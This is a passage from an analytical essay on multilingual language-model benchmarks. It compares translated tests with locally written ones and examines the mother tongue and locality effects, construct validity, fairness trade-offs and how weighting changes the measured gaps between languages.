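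Native speakers then wrote questions with one short answer that should not change over time. To make the questions difficult, the writers had to combine information from different parts of the passage. Two other people answered each question, and the researchers discarded it if either disagreed with the answer key. Translators put the English questions into the other 30 languages, and the questions from those languages into English.

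This design allows two comparisons, which an invented model's scores in Swedish can illustrate.

| Questions from | Asked in | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish pages | Swedish | 40% |
| Swedish pages | English | 34% |
| English pages | Swedish | 30% |

The mother tongue effect is the score on local questions in the local language minus the score on the same questions in English, here 40 − 34 = 6 points. The locality effect is the score on local questions minus the score on translated English questions, both in the local language, here 40 − 30 = 10 points. A positive locality effect means that a translated test would have underestimated the model in Swedish. The paper defines the sign of this effect in two opposite ways, and I use the one in its summary of the metrics and its chart of the results.

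Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest average, at 34.4 percent, with a parity gap of 34.8 points. GPT-4o's average was almost the same, at 34.0 percent, but its gap was 48.8 points. A version of Qwen2.5 72B had the smallest gap, at 8 points, but averaged only 2.5 percent.

Some of these scores reflect how models phrase their answers. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference answer word for word after some automatic cleaning. In Japanese, where answering in an incomplete sentence can be impolite, chat models often added the polite verb *desu* to a correct answer, and the researchers had to write a rule to remove it. They found no such fix for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reasoned at length in English and scored 4.8 percent on the English questions.

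The locality effect was close to zero for the best models when averaged over languages. For single languages it was large, ranging from −22 to +14 points for GPT-4o and from −21 to +15 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The order of the languages from easiest to hardest also differed between the translated and local questions. The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.78 using averages over all models, and between 0.54 and 0.65 for each of the three best models. A company deciding which languages needed work could therefore have picked different ones with the translated questions than with the local ones.

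It is less clear which choice would have been better, because the local questions differ in difficulty as well as in subject. Tagalog had the second-highest average score, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that its writers asked simpler questions. After translation into English, the local questions kept much the same order of difficulty, with a correlation of 0.79, so much of that order probably comes from the questions rather than the models' command of each language. Bengali is an exception. Its questions were among the hardest in Bengali but among the easiest in English, which suggests that the models knew the answers but had trouble with the language.

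The 11 models ranked in the same order on local and translated questions. As with *Cultivar*, this may not hold for models of similar ability, since the averages here ranged from 2.5 to 34.4 percent. Each average also covered many languages, and both sets of questions came from popular Wikipedia pages.

In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) ranked 29 models on machine-translated MMLU and on tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages, then measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, tau is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was as high as 0.89 for exams on widely taught school subjects but only 0.51 for SwedishFacts, a set of questions about Swedish people and events. The 29 models form 406 pairs, so the two tests disagreed on about 22 pairs in the first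 case and about 99 in the second.

Large, fluent models tend to do well on any test, which could explain much of this agreement. Thellmann and colleagues checked whether the translated score still helped predict the local one after controlling for a model's size and its reading ability in the language. For Swedish university entrance and licensing exams, the translated score explained a further 12.8 percent of the variation. For SwedishFacts, it did not add a statistically significant amount. SwedishFacts was also the only test without answer options, so the format may explain some of the difference. Translated MMLU still looks like a poor guide to which model knows most about Sweden.

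Newer models know much more, although their published scores are hard to compare with the original ones. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) uses *MultiLoKo*'s English questions to measure how well models transfer knowledge from English to other languages. GPT-5 scored 65.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.1, but these scores leave out the local questions from the other 30 languages. *MSQA*, the set of locally sourced factual questions in 11 language groups, is a better measure of local knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first of 21 models with an average of 68.7, while Seed-2.1-Pro ranged from 31.8 in its worst language to 61.8 in its best. Models with similar averages often had quite different strong and weak languages.

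### Asking in the local language

A person in Dhaka who wants to know about a Bengali singer can ask in Bengali or English. On average, the three best models in *MultiLoKo* answered local questions better in the local language than in English, by 3 to 6 points, a difference the paper calls the mother tongue effect. Even these models gave correct answers in both languages to fewer than half of the questions they got right in at least one.

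Tanwar and colleagues asked models in seven languages about the wars, leaders, national parks and monuments of nine countries. The models often answered questions about a country more accurately in English than in its main language.

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, think such results conflict because two effects pull in different directions. A model may understand English better in general, but have learned most of what it knows about Greece from Greek text. To separate these effects, they tested roughly 80 models on culturally neutral and local questions in 13 languages and in English. Using the type of item response model described earlier, they calculated

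knowledge gap = (local language − English, on local questions) − (local language − English, on neutral questions)

In Chinese, models did on average 0.44 logits worse than in English on the neutral questions but 0.48 better on the local ones, so the knowledge gap is 0.48 − (−0.44) = 0.92 in favour of Chinese. In Telugu and Nepali, which have far less training text, they did on average 1.22 logits worse than in English on neutral questions and 0.27 worse on local ones. English was therefore still the better choice for local questions, even though the knowledge gap was 0.95. The gap was positive in 98 percent of the combinations of model and place that the paper reports.

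The direction of translation may have inflated this result. The neutral questions came from *Global MMLU*, so they were written in English and translated into the local languages. The local questions were written in the local languages, and Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English. If translation makes a question slightly harder, it lowers the local-language score on the neutral questions and the English score on the local ones, and both changes widen the knowledge gap. Native speakers removed poor translations, which should have limited the problem.

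The same explanation might account for some of the disagreement between the earlier studies. Tanwar and colleagues wrote their questions in English and found an advantage for English, while *MultiLoKo*'s local questions were first written in the local languages and showed an advantage for those languages. A test that used both kinds of question, with speakers of each language writing half, could show how much of the mother tongue effect is real.

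### Whether local questions become trivia

Choosing local subjects by hand takes a lot of work. Haneda, Kishinami and colleagues (2026) automate the choice in *WikiOriginQA* by assuming that a subject belongs to the culture whose language edition of Wikipedia first had an article on it. For example, the first article on Kusatsu Onsen, a Japanese hot spring, should be in Japanese. They applied this rule to eight languages that are each official in a single country, and to English for comparison. GPT-5 wrote questions from the articles, translated them into English, and filtered out the weaker ones, leaving 26 to 120 per language.

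The rule works fairly well. In a check of the 108 Japanese questions, 96 were about something from Japan. Its errors included counting a protein as Ukrainian and, because of a missing link between articles, Luxembourg as Pashto. Most models did better on questions from English articles than on those from other languages, and this tendency was stronger in larger models. Questions from other languages were also easier when their subject had an English article.

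This fits the idea that models know most about subjects that have reached the English-speaking world, but the subjects were not equally well known. Among the English questions, 64 percent were about something with an article in at least one other language, compared with 31 percent for Japanese and 15 percent for Pashto. The English questions may have been easier because more people everywhere know the answers, as Haneda and colleagues partly acknowledge.

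Automatic marking may have widened the difference further. The program marked 79 of GPT-5's Japanese answers wrong, but 14 of these were acceptable and had been rejected mostly because the model spelled a name differently. Counting them would raise its Japanese score from 27 to 40 percent. Names from English articles should cause fewer such problems.

One Japanese question asks for the painter from Tokushima who left an art school in 1878 and later oversaw the art department at Doshisha. The question is about Japan, but few people there are likely to ask it. Wikipedia has more than 800,000 subjects whose first article was in Japanese, and choosing among them at random ignores how much they interest people. *MultiLoKo* takes interest into account when choosing pages, but not when choosing questions. People may visit a singer's page to see whether she has a new album, while the question writers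 had to ask something difficult whose answer could not change. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) attributes the low scores of even leading models on *MultiLoKo* to the obscurity of its questions.

Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Culture is Not Trivia*. Drawing on sociolinguistics, they describe culture as something people continually make and dispute as they interact. In one example, a Latina pupil at an American school addresses a rival in Spanish, and the rival tells her that her Spanish "ain't all that". Both treat Spanish as a sign of being properly Mexican, and the quarrel strengthens that link. A list of facts about Mexican Americans could include the language they speak but would miss how the two girls use it.

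Zhou and colleagues also argue that collecting statements about cultures mostly collects stereotypes. When a person in the American Midwest says "pop" for a fizzy drink, the word is a sign of where they come from, but "Midwesterners say pop" is a belief that people pass on, and it can persist after the habit ends. Datasets built from such statements also leave out whatever people do without commenting on it. This criticism applies best to material from online discussions of cultural differences, and less to *MultiLoKo*, whose questions are about particular people and events.

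Factual questions can still be useful as an indirect measure. A model that correctly answers hundreds of minor questions about Estonia has probably been trained on a lot of Estonian text, and may have learned more important things from it. But a good score on one part of a culture doesn't guarantee a good score on another. On *MSQA*, most models scored higher on beliefs and values than on history, cultural symbols and social norms.

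Zhou and colleagues would rather developers aim for localisation, which means adapting a particular product to a particular group of users. Developers of a recipe app need to know which ingredients their users can substitute for others. For a health chatbot, Zhou and colleagues suggest that differences in medical knowledge may matter more than nationality. Localisation makes choosing subjects much easier, because the product determines what people will ask. It helps less with a general chatbot, whose users may ask about both recipes and illnesses.

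### Curiosity and need

Even a perfect record of what people look up would show their curiosity better than their needs. A page on a popular actor can get many more visitors than one on a childhood disease, but the parents who look up the disease need a correct answer more. Hershcovich and colleagues' two sources of interest, fashion and the conditions people live in, differ in the same way, and page visits probably reflect fashion more.

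The choice of weights can decide which model scores higher. Suppose model A answers 90 percent of entertainment questions and 50 percent of health questions correctly, while model B answers 70 and 80 percent. If nine in ten page visits concern entertainment, weighting the questions by visits gives A a score of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 86 and B a score of 71. If both subjects count equally, the same answers give A 70 and B 75.

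*CaLMQA* comes closer to what speakers need because many of its questions are ones people chose to ask. It defines a culturally specific question as one that people from the cultures associated with a language are more likely than others to ask, or the only ones to ask. This definition is based on salience, whereas most of the other tests measure local knowledge. Arora and colleagues collected 923 questions from online forums for 11 languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean. For 12 languages with little text online, such as Afar, Kirundi and Tongan, they paid native speakers to write another 548. The questions cover subjects such as traditions, laws and news, and need answers of a paragraph or more.

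For comparison, the researchers translated 51 general questions from an English forum into the other languages. Native speakers of five languages then rated the best models' answers, and answers to the general questions were twice as likely to receive high ratings. The general questions were mostly about science, so the subject may explain part of this difference. The models date from 2024, and some of their failures were very basic. When asked a question in Afar, most of them answered in Afar only 24 to 32 percent of the time.

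Forum questions are also a skewed sample of what people need to know. People tend to post questions they couldn't easily answer elsewhere, and may not ask about debts or a pregnancy. Arora and colleagues also told their workers to pick complex, culturally specific questions, so the collection doesn't show how common such questions are. Experts can choose the subjects instead, as OpenAI's did for IndQA, but what they consider important may differ from what the public wants to know.

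A benchmark should include some questions that people ask out of curiosity, because they use chatbots for entertainment as well as advice. It is harder to account for the interests of people who leave no record of them. Afar has no Wikipedia, so researchers can't count page visits in it. Logs of chatbot conversations would show what users ask, but they would underrepresent people for whom the chatbot works badly. Someone who asks a question in Afar and gets an answer in another language may not ask a second one.

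## Fairness: what equal scores across languages do and do not show

A developer who says a model "works equally well in English and Javanese" could mean four different things. The weakest claim is that the model got the same score on the same questions in both languages. A stronger claim is that it has the same ability in both, for example that it understands chemistry equally well. The developer could also mean that the model is equally useful to speakers of the two languages, or that it respects their norms equally, which includes addressing people properly and taking their values seriously when it gives advice.

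A model can have equal scores across languages without equal ability, equal ability without equal usefulness, and equal usefulness without showing speakers equal respect. If the Javanese translations are easier than the original questions, equal scores hide a lower ability in Javanese. A model that knows the same chemistry in both languages is less useful to Javanese speakers if they mostly want help with something else. And a model can give an elderly man correct directions in the speech level he uses with close friends, which is useful but disrespectful. Similar scores can also be uniformly low. On *MultiLoKo*, the model with the smallest parity gap answered only 2.5 percent of the questions correctly.

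### From equal scores to equal usefulness

Usefulness is a construct, something nobody can measure directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many unfair computer systems result from a mismatch between a construct and what developers measured in its place. One of their examples is software that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but they predicted whose care would cost the most because they assumed that sicker people cost more. Black patients often had less access to care, so their care had cost less than that of equally ill white patients. In one such system, only 18 percent of the selected patients were Black.

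The software may have predicted costs very well, but it lacked construct validity, the degree to which a measurement supports conclusions about the concept it is meant to measure. A translated benchmark can measure exam knowledge accurately and still lack construct validity if developers treat the result as a measure of usefulness.

If a model scores the same in English and Javanese, one might argue that it is equally useful to speakers of both languages. This argument assumes that equal scores mean equal ability, that the test covers what both groups want from the model, that the model can do in ordinary conversations what it can do on the test, and that equal ability is worth the same to both groups.

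Equal scores across languages show equal ability only if the test measures the same ability in the same way in each language. This condition, called measurement equivalence, often fails. Dhar and colleagues found that nearly a third of the *Global MMLU* items they examined were significantly harder or easier in other languages than in English. These differences may cancel out over a whole test, but evaluators need to show that they do.

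Jacobs and Wallach use the term content validity for whether a test covers what people want it to. Most translated benchmarks are weakest at this step because they leave out register and local subjects almost entirely. The omission can be hard to see from the scores. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from mathematics. If a benchmark reuses questions from an exam that forbids calculators, those questions will use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model can do well on every question and still fail with larger numbers.

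Test scores can show how well a model will do in ordinary conversations only if they have predictive validity, meaning that they predict something relevant that the test did not measure. A model that picks the right options on a multiple-choice test in Javanese may still write poor Javanese, because the test does not measure writing.

The last premise gets the least attention. Two groups can get equally accurate answers and benefit unequally, because a wrong answer about a child's fever does more harm where the nearest doctor is a day's journey away than where the parents can phone one. No improvement in the benchmark would reveal this. Jacobs and Wallach treat the consequences of using a measurement as part of its validity, though other traditions would treat the two separately.

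Benchmark developers often provide little evidence for any of these steps. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences, most of them not specifically multilingual. Only 53.4 percent of the papers presented evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. The 53.4 percent includes even papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured what users want. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages matter less than the general picture.

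### Fairness has more than one measure

Even with a perfect test, developers would still have to decide what should be equal. Jacobs and Wallach describe a dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates an American defendant's risk of reoffending. Journalists showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. The company behind it replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Researchers then proved that a system like COMPAS can't meet both standards when the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ.

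The same conflict can arise between languages. Suppose a safety filter checks 1,000 messages in each of two languages, and 200 are abusive in language A and 100 in language B. In both languages, the filter blocks 80 percent of the abusive messages and mistakenly blocks 5 percent of the harmless ones, so a benchmark that reported these two rates would show equal scores. The filter blocks 160 abusive and 40 harmless messages in A, and 80 abusive and 45 harmless messages in B. A blocked message is therefore harmless 20 percent of the time in A and 36 percent in B.

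If moderators treated every blocked message as evidence against its sender, a larger share of the people they accused would be innocent in B. A developer could make the filter more cautious about blocking messages in B, but it would then let more abuse through. Jacobs and Wallach argue that disputes like this are about values, and that putting them in mathematical terms hides the choice from the people it affects.

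### How the size of the gap depends on weights

The invented scores in the table, for one model on three tests, show the effect of leaving things out of a test.

| | English | Javanese | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated knowledge questions | 90 | 89 | 1 |
| Choosing the right register | 95 | 55 | 40 |
| Local topics | 80 | 45 | 35 |

A developer who publishes only the knowledge test reports a gap of one point. To combine all three, the developer has to give each a weight, and the weights must add up to 1:

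overall gap = 1 × (weight of knowledge) + 40 × (weight of register) + 35 × (weight of local topics)

If the knowledge test has a weight of 0.6 and the other two tests have 0.2 each, English scores 89 and Javanese 73.4, a gap of 15.6 points. The gap falls to about 4.7 points with weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and rises to 25.3 with equal weights. Publishing only the knowledge score is also a choice of weights, because it gives the other two tests a weight of zero, and that choice is hard to defend.

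Javanese scores lower on all three tests, so it stays behind however the tests are weighted. The weights only affect whether the gap looks negligible or serious, but that may be all that matters to a company deciding whether to pay for more Javanese data.

The two groups may also need different weights. Most Javanese speakers also know Indonesian, the language of school and government, and may prefer it for questions about chemistry. They might use Javanese mainly to write to relatives or prepare a wedding speech, tasks where register matters most. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the Javanese score falls to 58.8, about 30 points below the English score calculated with English speakers' own weights. This comparison is closer to what "equally useful" means, but it no longer measures the same mixture of abilities in both languages.

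A weighted average also lets a high score on one test make up for a low score on another. A model's knowledge of chemistry doesn't help a user whose letter to a future father-in-law is in the wrong speech level. For uses like this, the lowest of the three scores is more informative than any average. The average also treats a point on one test as equal to a point on another, although choosing a register is much easier in English, which has no speech levels like those of Javanese.

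Records of what people ask could provide some of the weights. Wu and colleagues had a language model sort 10,000 requests in each of six large languages, taken from two public collections of chatbot conversations. Writing tasks made up 30 to 45 percent of the requests in every language, and mathematics only 3 to 7 percent. These categories are too broad to support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that users everywhere share much the same interests, because a condolence letter in Russian and a cover letter in English both count as writing. The two collections also serve mainly research, so their users are not typical. Most multilingual benchmarks give register no weight, but the large share of writing tasks is still a good reason to give it some.

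Developers have the best usage data, but they benefit from weights that make the gaps between languages look small. If the claim is about usefulness to Javanese speakers, Javanese speakers have the best right to set the weights, but they will disagree, as a student and a grandmother probably would. Developers can largely avoid the problem by publishing the range of gaps that reasonable weights produce, and the separate scores so that anyone can apply their own weights.

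### Whether scores predict what users prefer

The best-known evidence on whether benchmark scores predict people's judgements is the comparison with Chatbot Arena votes by Wu and colleagues, in which the local Chinese test had a correlation of 0.68, machine-translated MMLU 0.47 and *Global MMLU* 0.49. These are Spearman correlations, which compare ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here, d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. With 30 models, a model's two ranks typically differ by about seven places at a correlation of 0.68 and about nine at 0.47. The local test was better, but neither test would be a reliable way to choose between two good models.

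Thirty models are also too few for precise estimates. By the usual approximation, the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.4 to 0.8 for the local test and from 0.1 to 0.7 for machine-translated MMLU. The difference between the two correlations is somewhat more certain than these overlapping ranges suggest, because both tests ranked the same models. However, Wu and colleagues report no statistical test of that difference.

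Like the translated school mathematics problems, a machine-translated set of science questions called ARC predicted votes better than the local test did, with a correlation of 0.82. Few people ask chatbots for help with mathematics, so a test can evidently predict votes without covering what the voters wanted. This is probably because models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at most things. The link may not last, because training a model heavily on school mathematics would raise its score without making it any better at writing letters.

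It is also unclear whose judgements the votes represent. Wu and colleagues used the Arena ratings from December 30, 2024, but when describing their method they don't specify whether they used only votes on Chinese conversations. If the ratings included votes in all languages, a high correlation would show little about what Chinese speakers prefer.

These correlations compare different models in the same language, not one model's performance across languages, which is their main limitation for judging fairness. If every model were half as helpful in Javanese as in English, the models would rank the same in both languages. A Javanese test could match that ranking perfectly without revealing that Javanese speakers get half the help.

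### The same question in six languages

A more direct approach is to ask a model the same open-ended question in several languages and compare the answers. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (Jain and Chopra, 2026) did this with 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education. Gemini 2.5 Flash translated the questions from English into Hindi, Chinese, Brazilian Portuguese, Swahili and Hebrew. Five mid-sized open models answered each question ten times in each language. They included two Aya models and Sarvam-m, which its developer adapted for India. Cohere's Command A model then rated the answers out of five.

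All five models got their best ratings in English. Answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese. The questions mention no country or custom, so missing local knowledge is not the obvious explanation.

To check whether the judge simply gave Hindi text lower scores, Jain and Chopra translated some of the English answers into Hindi and some of the Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still got higher ratings after translation into Hindi, which is good evidence that the difference lies in what the answers contain. The judge could still be biased towards content typical of English-language advice, since no Hindi speakers rated the answers. People had no part in setting the scoring standard either, because Jain and Chopra calibrated the judge with answers that another Cohere model had written to deserve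 each score from one to five.

The differences were statistically significant for every model, with extremely small p-values. But each model's 200 answers in a language come from only 20 questions, and the ten answers to each question are not independent evidence. The result is therefore convincing for these questions but less certain for others. The questions also come from an analysis of English requests only, so they may not be the ones Swahili speakers would ask.

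Additional training seems to improve answers in Hindi. Sarvam-m and Magistral, from the French company Mistral, started from the same Mistral model. Sarvam-m gave its better answers in English and Hindi, and Magistral in English, Chinese and Portuguese. Developers can therefore fix at least part of the lower quality in Hindi.

### What developers report and what the tests reward

Large developers mostly report translated tests, though they differ in how much detail they give. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss gives a score for each of 14 languages, so anyone can calculate the parity gap. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives only an average for each of two multilingual tests. One is the 94.0 percent on *Global MMLU*. The other is 93.0 percent on MILU, which tests culturally grounded knowledge in English and ten languages of India. (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2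 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the model's successor in November.)

An average of 94 over 42 languages could mean a score of 94 in every language, or 97 in 35 languages and 79 in the other seven. Anthropic does not claim that the model performs equally well in all of them, and the card states that "output quality varies by language". But a Yoruba speaker can't tell from the average whether the model is worse in Yoruba, or by how much. The developer must already have the lowest score, and could publish it next to the average without further testing.

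OpenAI has been unusually frank about the limits of MMMLU, its own translated test. When it introduced IndQA, it called MMMLU saturated, meaning the best models all score too high for the test to be useful in comparing them. It added that existing tests don't adequately capture context, culture, history and "the things that matter to people where they live". The company says it aims to create similar benchmarks for other languages and regions, but it gives no date or list of languages, so outsiders can't hold it to that aim as they could to a promise of, say, 20 languages by 2028.

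Relying on translated tests may also affect what developers build. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) compared two kinds of test in Japanese: translated tests meant to measure skills that don't depend on language, such as mathematics, and tests of Japanese culture. The paper estimated each model's training compute by multiplying its number of parameters by the amount of text it had processed. Scores on the translated tests rose with the logarithm of total training compute, whatever the language of the text, while scores on the cultural tests rose with the logarithm of the compute used on Japanese text.

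Takase and Honda conclude that a developer who only wants higher scores on translated tests has "limited incentive" to add much training text in other languages. English text is plentiful, and adding more of it also raises the Japanese mathematics score. The table shows three of the models in their study. ABEJA is a Qwen model trained further on Japanese. Sarashina was trained on a large amount of Japanese text from the start and is less than a tenth of Qwen's size.

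| Model | Translated mathematics | NIILC (culture) | JMMLU, Japanese part (culture) | JAQKET (culture) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 76.0 | 26.8 | 84.3 | 49.9 |
| ABEJA 32B | 32.8 | 42.5 | 90.9 | 70.5 |
| Sarashina2.2 3B | 60.4 | 52.0 | 81.9 | 68.2 |

The further training raised the Qwen model's scores on all three cultural tests by 7 to 21 points but sharply lowered its mathematics score in Japanese. The model still got 90.8 percent on the same problems in English, so it had lost little of its mathematical ability. The failures more likely came from something about how it wrote its answers in Japanese.

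Further Japanese training raised another model's score on translated general knowledge from 28.7 to 36.2, so translated tests do sometimes reward such training, and the incentive is weaker than the paper's argument requires. The lines that Takase and Honda fitted explain only about 60 percent of the variation between models, and they had to use each model's generated text to estimate how much Japanese it was trained on. The study covers one language and models of up to 32 billion parameters. Developers also have reasons to improve a language besides benchmark scores. OpenAI says India is ChatGPT's second-largest market, which is probably a stronger incentive to improve Indian languages than any leaderboard. Languages with fewer or poorer speakers may not offer developers that commercial incentive.

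### What translated tests do well

Translated tests are still useful because they are cheap to produce, and many languages would realistically have no test without them. OpenAI needed 261 experts to cover 12 languages with IndQA, while *Global MMLU* covers 42 by translating an existing test.

They also expose large failures. Takase and Honda tested several models on MGSM, a set of translated school mathematics problems, and the table shows the percentage of correct answers in four of the languages.

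| Model | English | Japanese | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.8 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 87.2 | 76.0 | 58.0 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.6 | 77.6 | 84.0 | 74.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.0 | 75.6 | 82.8 | 84.4 |

Qwen2.5 failed about 43 percent of the problems in Swahili and 13 percent in English. This gap is enough to show, without any cultural analysis, that the model served Swahili-speaking pupils badly. The next version cut the gap between English and Telugu from 29 points to 12, so the test can also measure progress.

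Qwen3 and Gemma 3 both scored lower in Japanese than in Telugu, although far more Japanese text is available for training. The cause may be a problem with the Japanese translation or with how the scoring program reads Japanese answers. A team that finds such a gap should have someone read the failed answers before concluding that the model is bad at Japanese.

Translated tests are generally better at showing that a model isn't ready for use in a language than at showing that it is. If the translation is sound, a model that can't follow a simple word problem in Swahili is unlikely to write a good letter in Swahili, but a model that solves every problem may still write a bad one.

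Scores on translated tests are often sufficient for choosing between models, since the order of the models changed little or not at all between translated and local content in *MultiLoKo* and *Cultivar*. The exceptions are likely to be models built for one language. Sarashina scored 16 points below Qwen2.5 in Japanese mathematics but well above it on two of the three cultural tests. Someone who used the mathematics scores to choose between them for a Japanese museum would pick the wrong model.

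### Unequal treatment within a language

Equal scores across languages can coexist with large differences among the speakers of one language. For example, a model might handle 90 percent of requests correctly when people write in the standard form of their language, but 50 percent when they write in a regional dialect. If the test uses only the standard form, the model scores 90, and if it also scores 90 in English, the measured gap between the two languages is zero. If a fifth of the speakers use the dialect, the average across all speakers is 82 percent, which is well above the rate for dialect speakers and below the rate for everyone else.

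Test writers tend to come from the groups that a model already serves well. Translators and exam authors are highly educated and write the standard language. OpenAI's experts for IndQA include professors, an award-winning poet and a heritage curator, so the questions draw on a variety of subjects but not of social classes. The panel also includes a Tamil writer who campaigns for caste equity. IndQA also covers Hinglish, which is common in conversation and which a test in textbook Hindi would miss.

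Dialect is only one of the differences that matter among speakers of the same language. A Muslim in Lucknow and a Hindu in Varanasi may both ask in standard Hindi how to plan a sister's wedding. If the model describes Hindu rites to both, both answers would count as correct under an answer key based on what most people in India do.

Jacobs and Wallach describe a debate between group fairness, which requires a system to treat groups similarly, and individual fairness, which requires it to treat similar people similarly. A system can be fair between groups and still treat some of their members badly. Splitting the speakers of a language into smaller groups reduces this problem but never removes it, because people within each group still differ.

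Small samples also limit what a test can show about minorities. Suppose 50 of a test's 500 questions come from a minority. If the model gets about 70 percent right, the standard error is 6.5 points for the minority's questions and 2.2 for the rest. The gap between the two groups would have to exceed about 13 points to be statistically significant, so the test would usually miss a real gap of ten points. To detect a gap that size reliably, it needs several hundred questions from the minority, far more than the minority would get in proportion to its population.

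Testers also have to know who belongs to which group. Jacobs and Wallach recommend asking people, and warn that inferring traits such as race or gender from other data is likely to do harm. Benchmark organisers can easily ask their contributors about region, religion or schooling. A company checking how its chatbot treats real users of different castes should not guess caste from surnames, even though that would be tempting.

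### Guessing a person's culture from their language

Developers may overcorrect for Western defaults by treating the user's language as a sign of the user's culture. Some models already seem to do something like this. Jain and Chopra translated all the answers in their study into English and had a language model classify each as Western, Indian, Chinese, African, Latin American or Jewish. It assigned most answers to the culture associated with the language of the question, although the questions were deliberately neutral.

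The strength of the effect is uncertain because the categories did not include "no particular culture". An answer about saving money that mentioned rupees once would have to count as Indian. The categories also show how easily people can be stereotyped by their language. Many Hebrew speakers are not Jewish, and "African" puts a Swahili speaker in Mombasa in the same group as people in Lagos and Cairo.

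Some local context is helpful, since a person who asks about income tax in Hindi probably pays it in India. But a Hindi speaker in Toronto who gets the Indian rules may file the wrong form, and a Kenyan who writes in English may get American ones. The harm is greater when the assumption concerns values. If a model answers a young woman's question about her career by stressing her duties to her in-laws, only because she wrote in Hindi, it treats her as a representative of a group. Giving everyone the same reply would avoid this, but that reply would mostly reflect the norms of whoever shaped the model, which was the original problem.

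A reasonable rule is that a model should guess only when a mistake would do little harm. It can guess the currency if the reply names it, because the user can easily correct it. It should ask a short question rather than guess how much someone defers to their parents. Testers can check both kinds of behaviour with matched prompts. They could ask the tax question in Hindi once without naming a country, once naming India and once naming Canada. A good model would give the right rules when it knows the country, and otherwise state which country it has assumed. For the career question, they could vary only the language and check whether the advice becomes more or less deferential.

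### Claims that fit their evidence

Most overstatements in this field come from leaving out what a test covered, which models were tested or who judged the answers. For each of several results, the table gives a claim that overstates it and a claim that it supports.

| Result | Too strong | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 averages 94.0 percent on *Global MMLU* | The model works equally well in 42 languages. | Averaged over 42 languages, the model answers 94 percent of a set of translated exam questions correctly. |
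| The invented Javanese scores | The model serves Javanese and English speakers equally well. | The model answers general knowledge questions about equally well in both languages, but is much worse in Javanese at choosing a register and at local topics. |
| The ratings by Jain and Chopra | AI gives Hindi speakers worse advice. | A judge model rated five mid-sized models' answers to 20 translated questions lower in Hindi than in English. |
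| The Chinese correlations by Wu and colleagues | Local tests predict usefulness better than translated ones. | One local exam test matched user votes better than translated MMLU did, but less well than translated science and mathematics. |
| The English role-plays in TaarofBench | Language models don't know Persian manners. | In English, five models from 2024 followed the rules of taarof about as often as people with no Iranian background. |

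A claim that a model is equally useful across languages needs different evidence, such as speakers' own reports of whether it helped with questions they brought. With invented numbers, such a result might read: "We recruited 600 Javanese speakers and 600 English speakers from several regions and age groups, and each brought five questions of their own. Of the Javanese speakers, 81 percent said the model gave them what they needed, as did 83 percent of the English speakers. The lowest figure for any region or age group was 74 percent."
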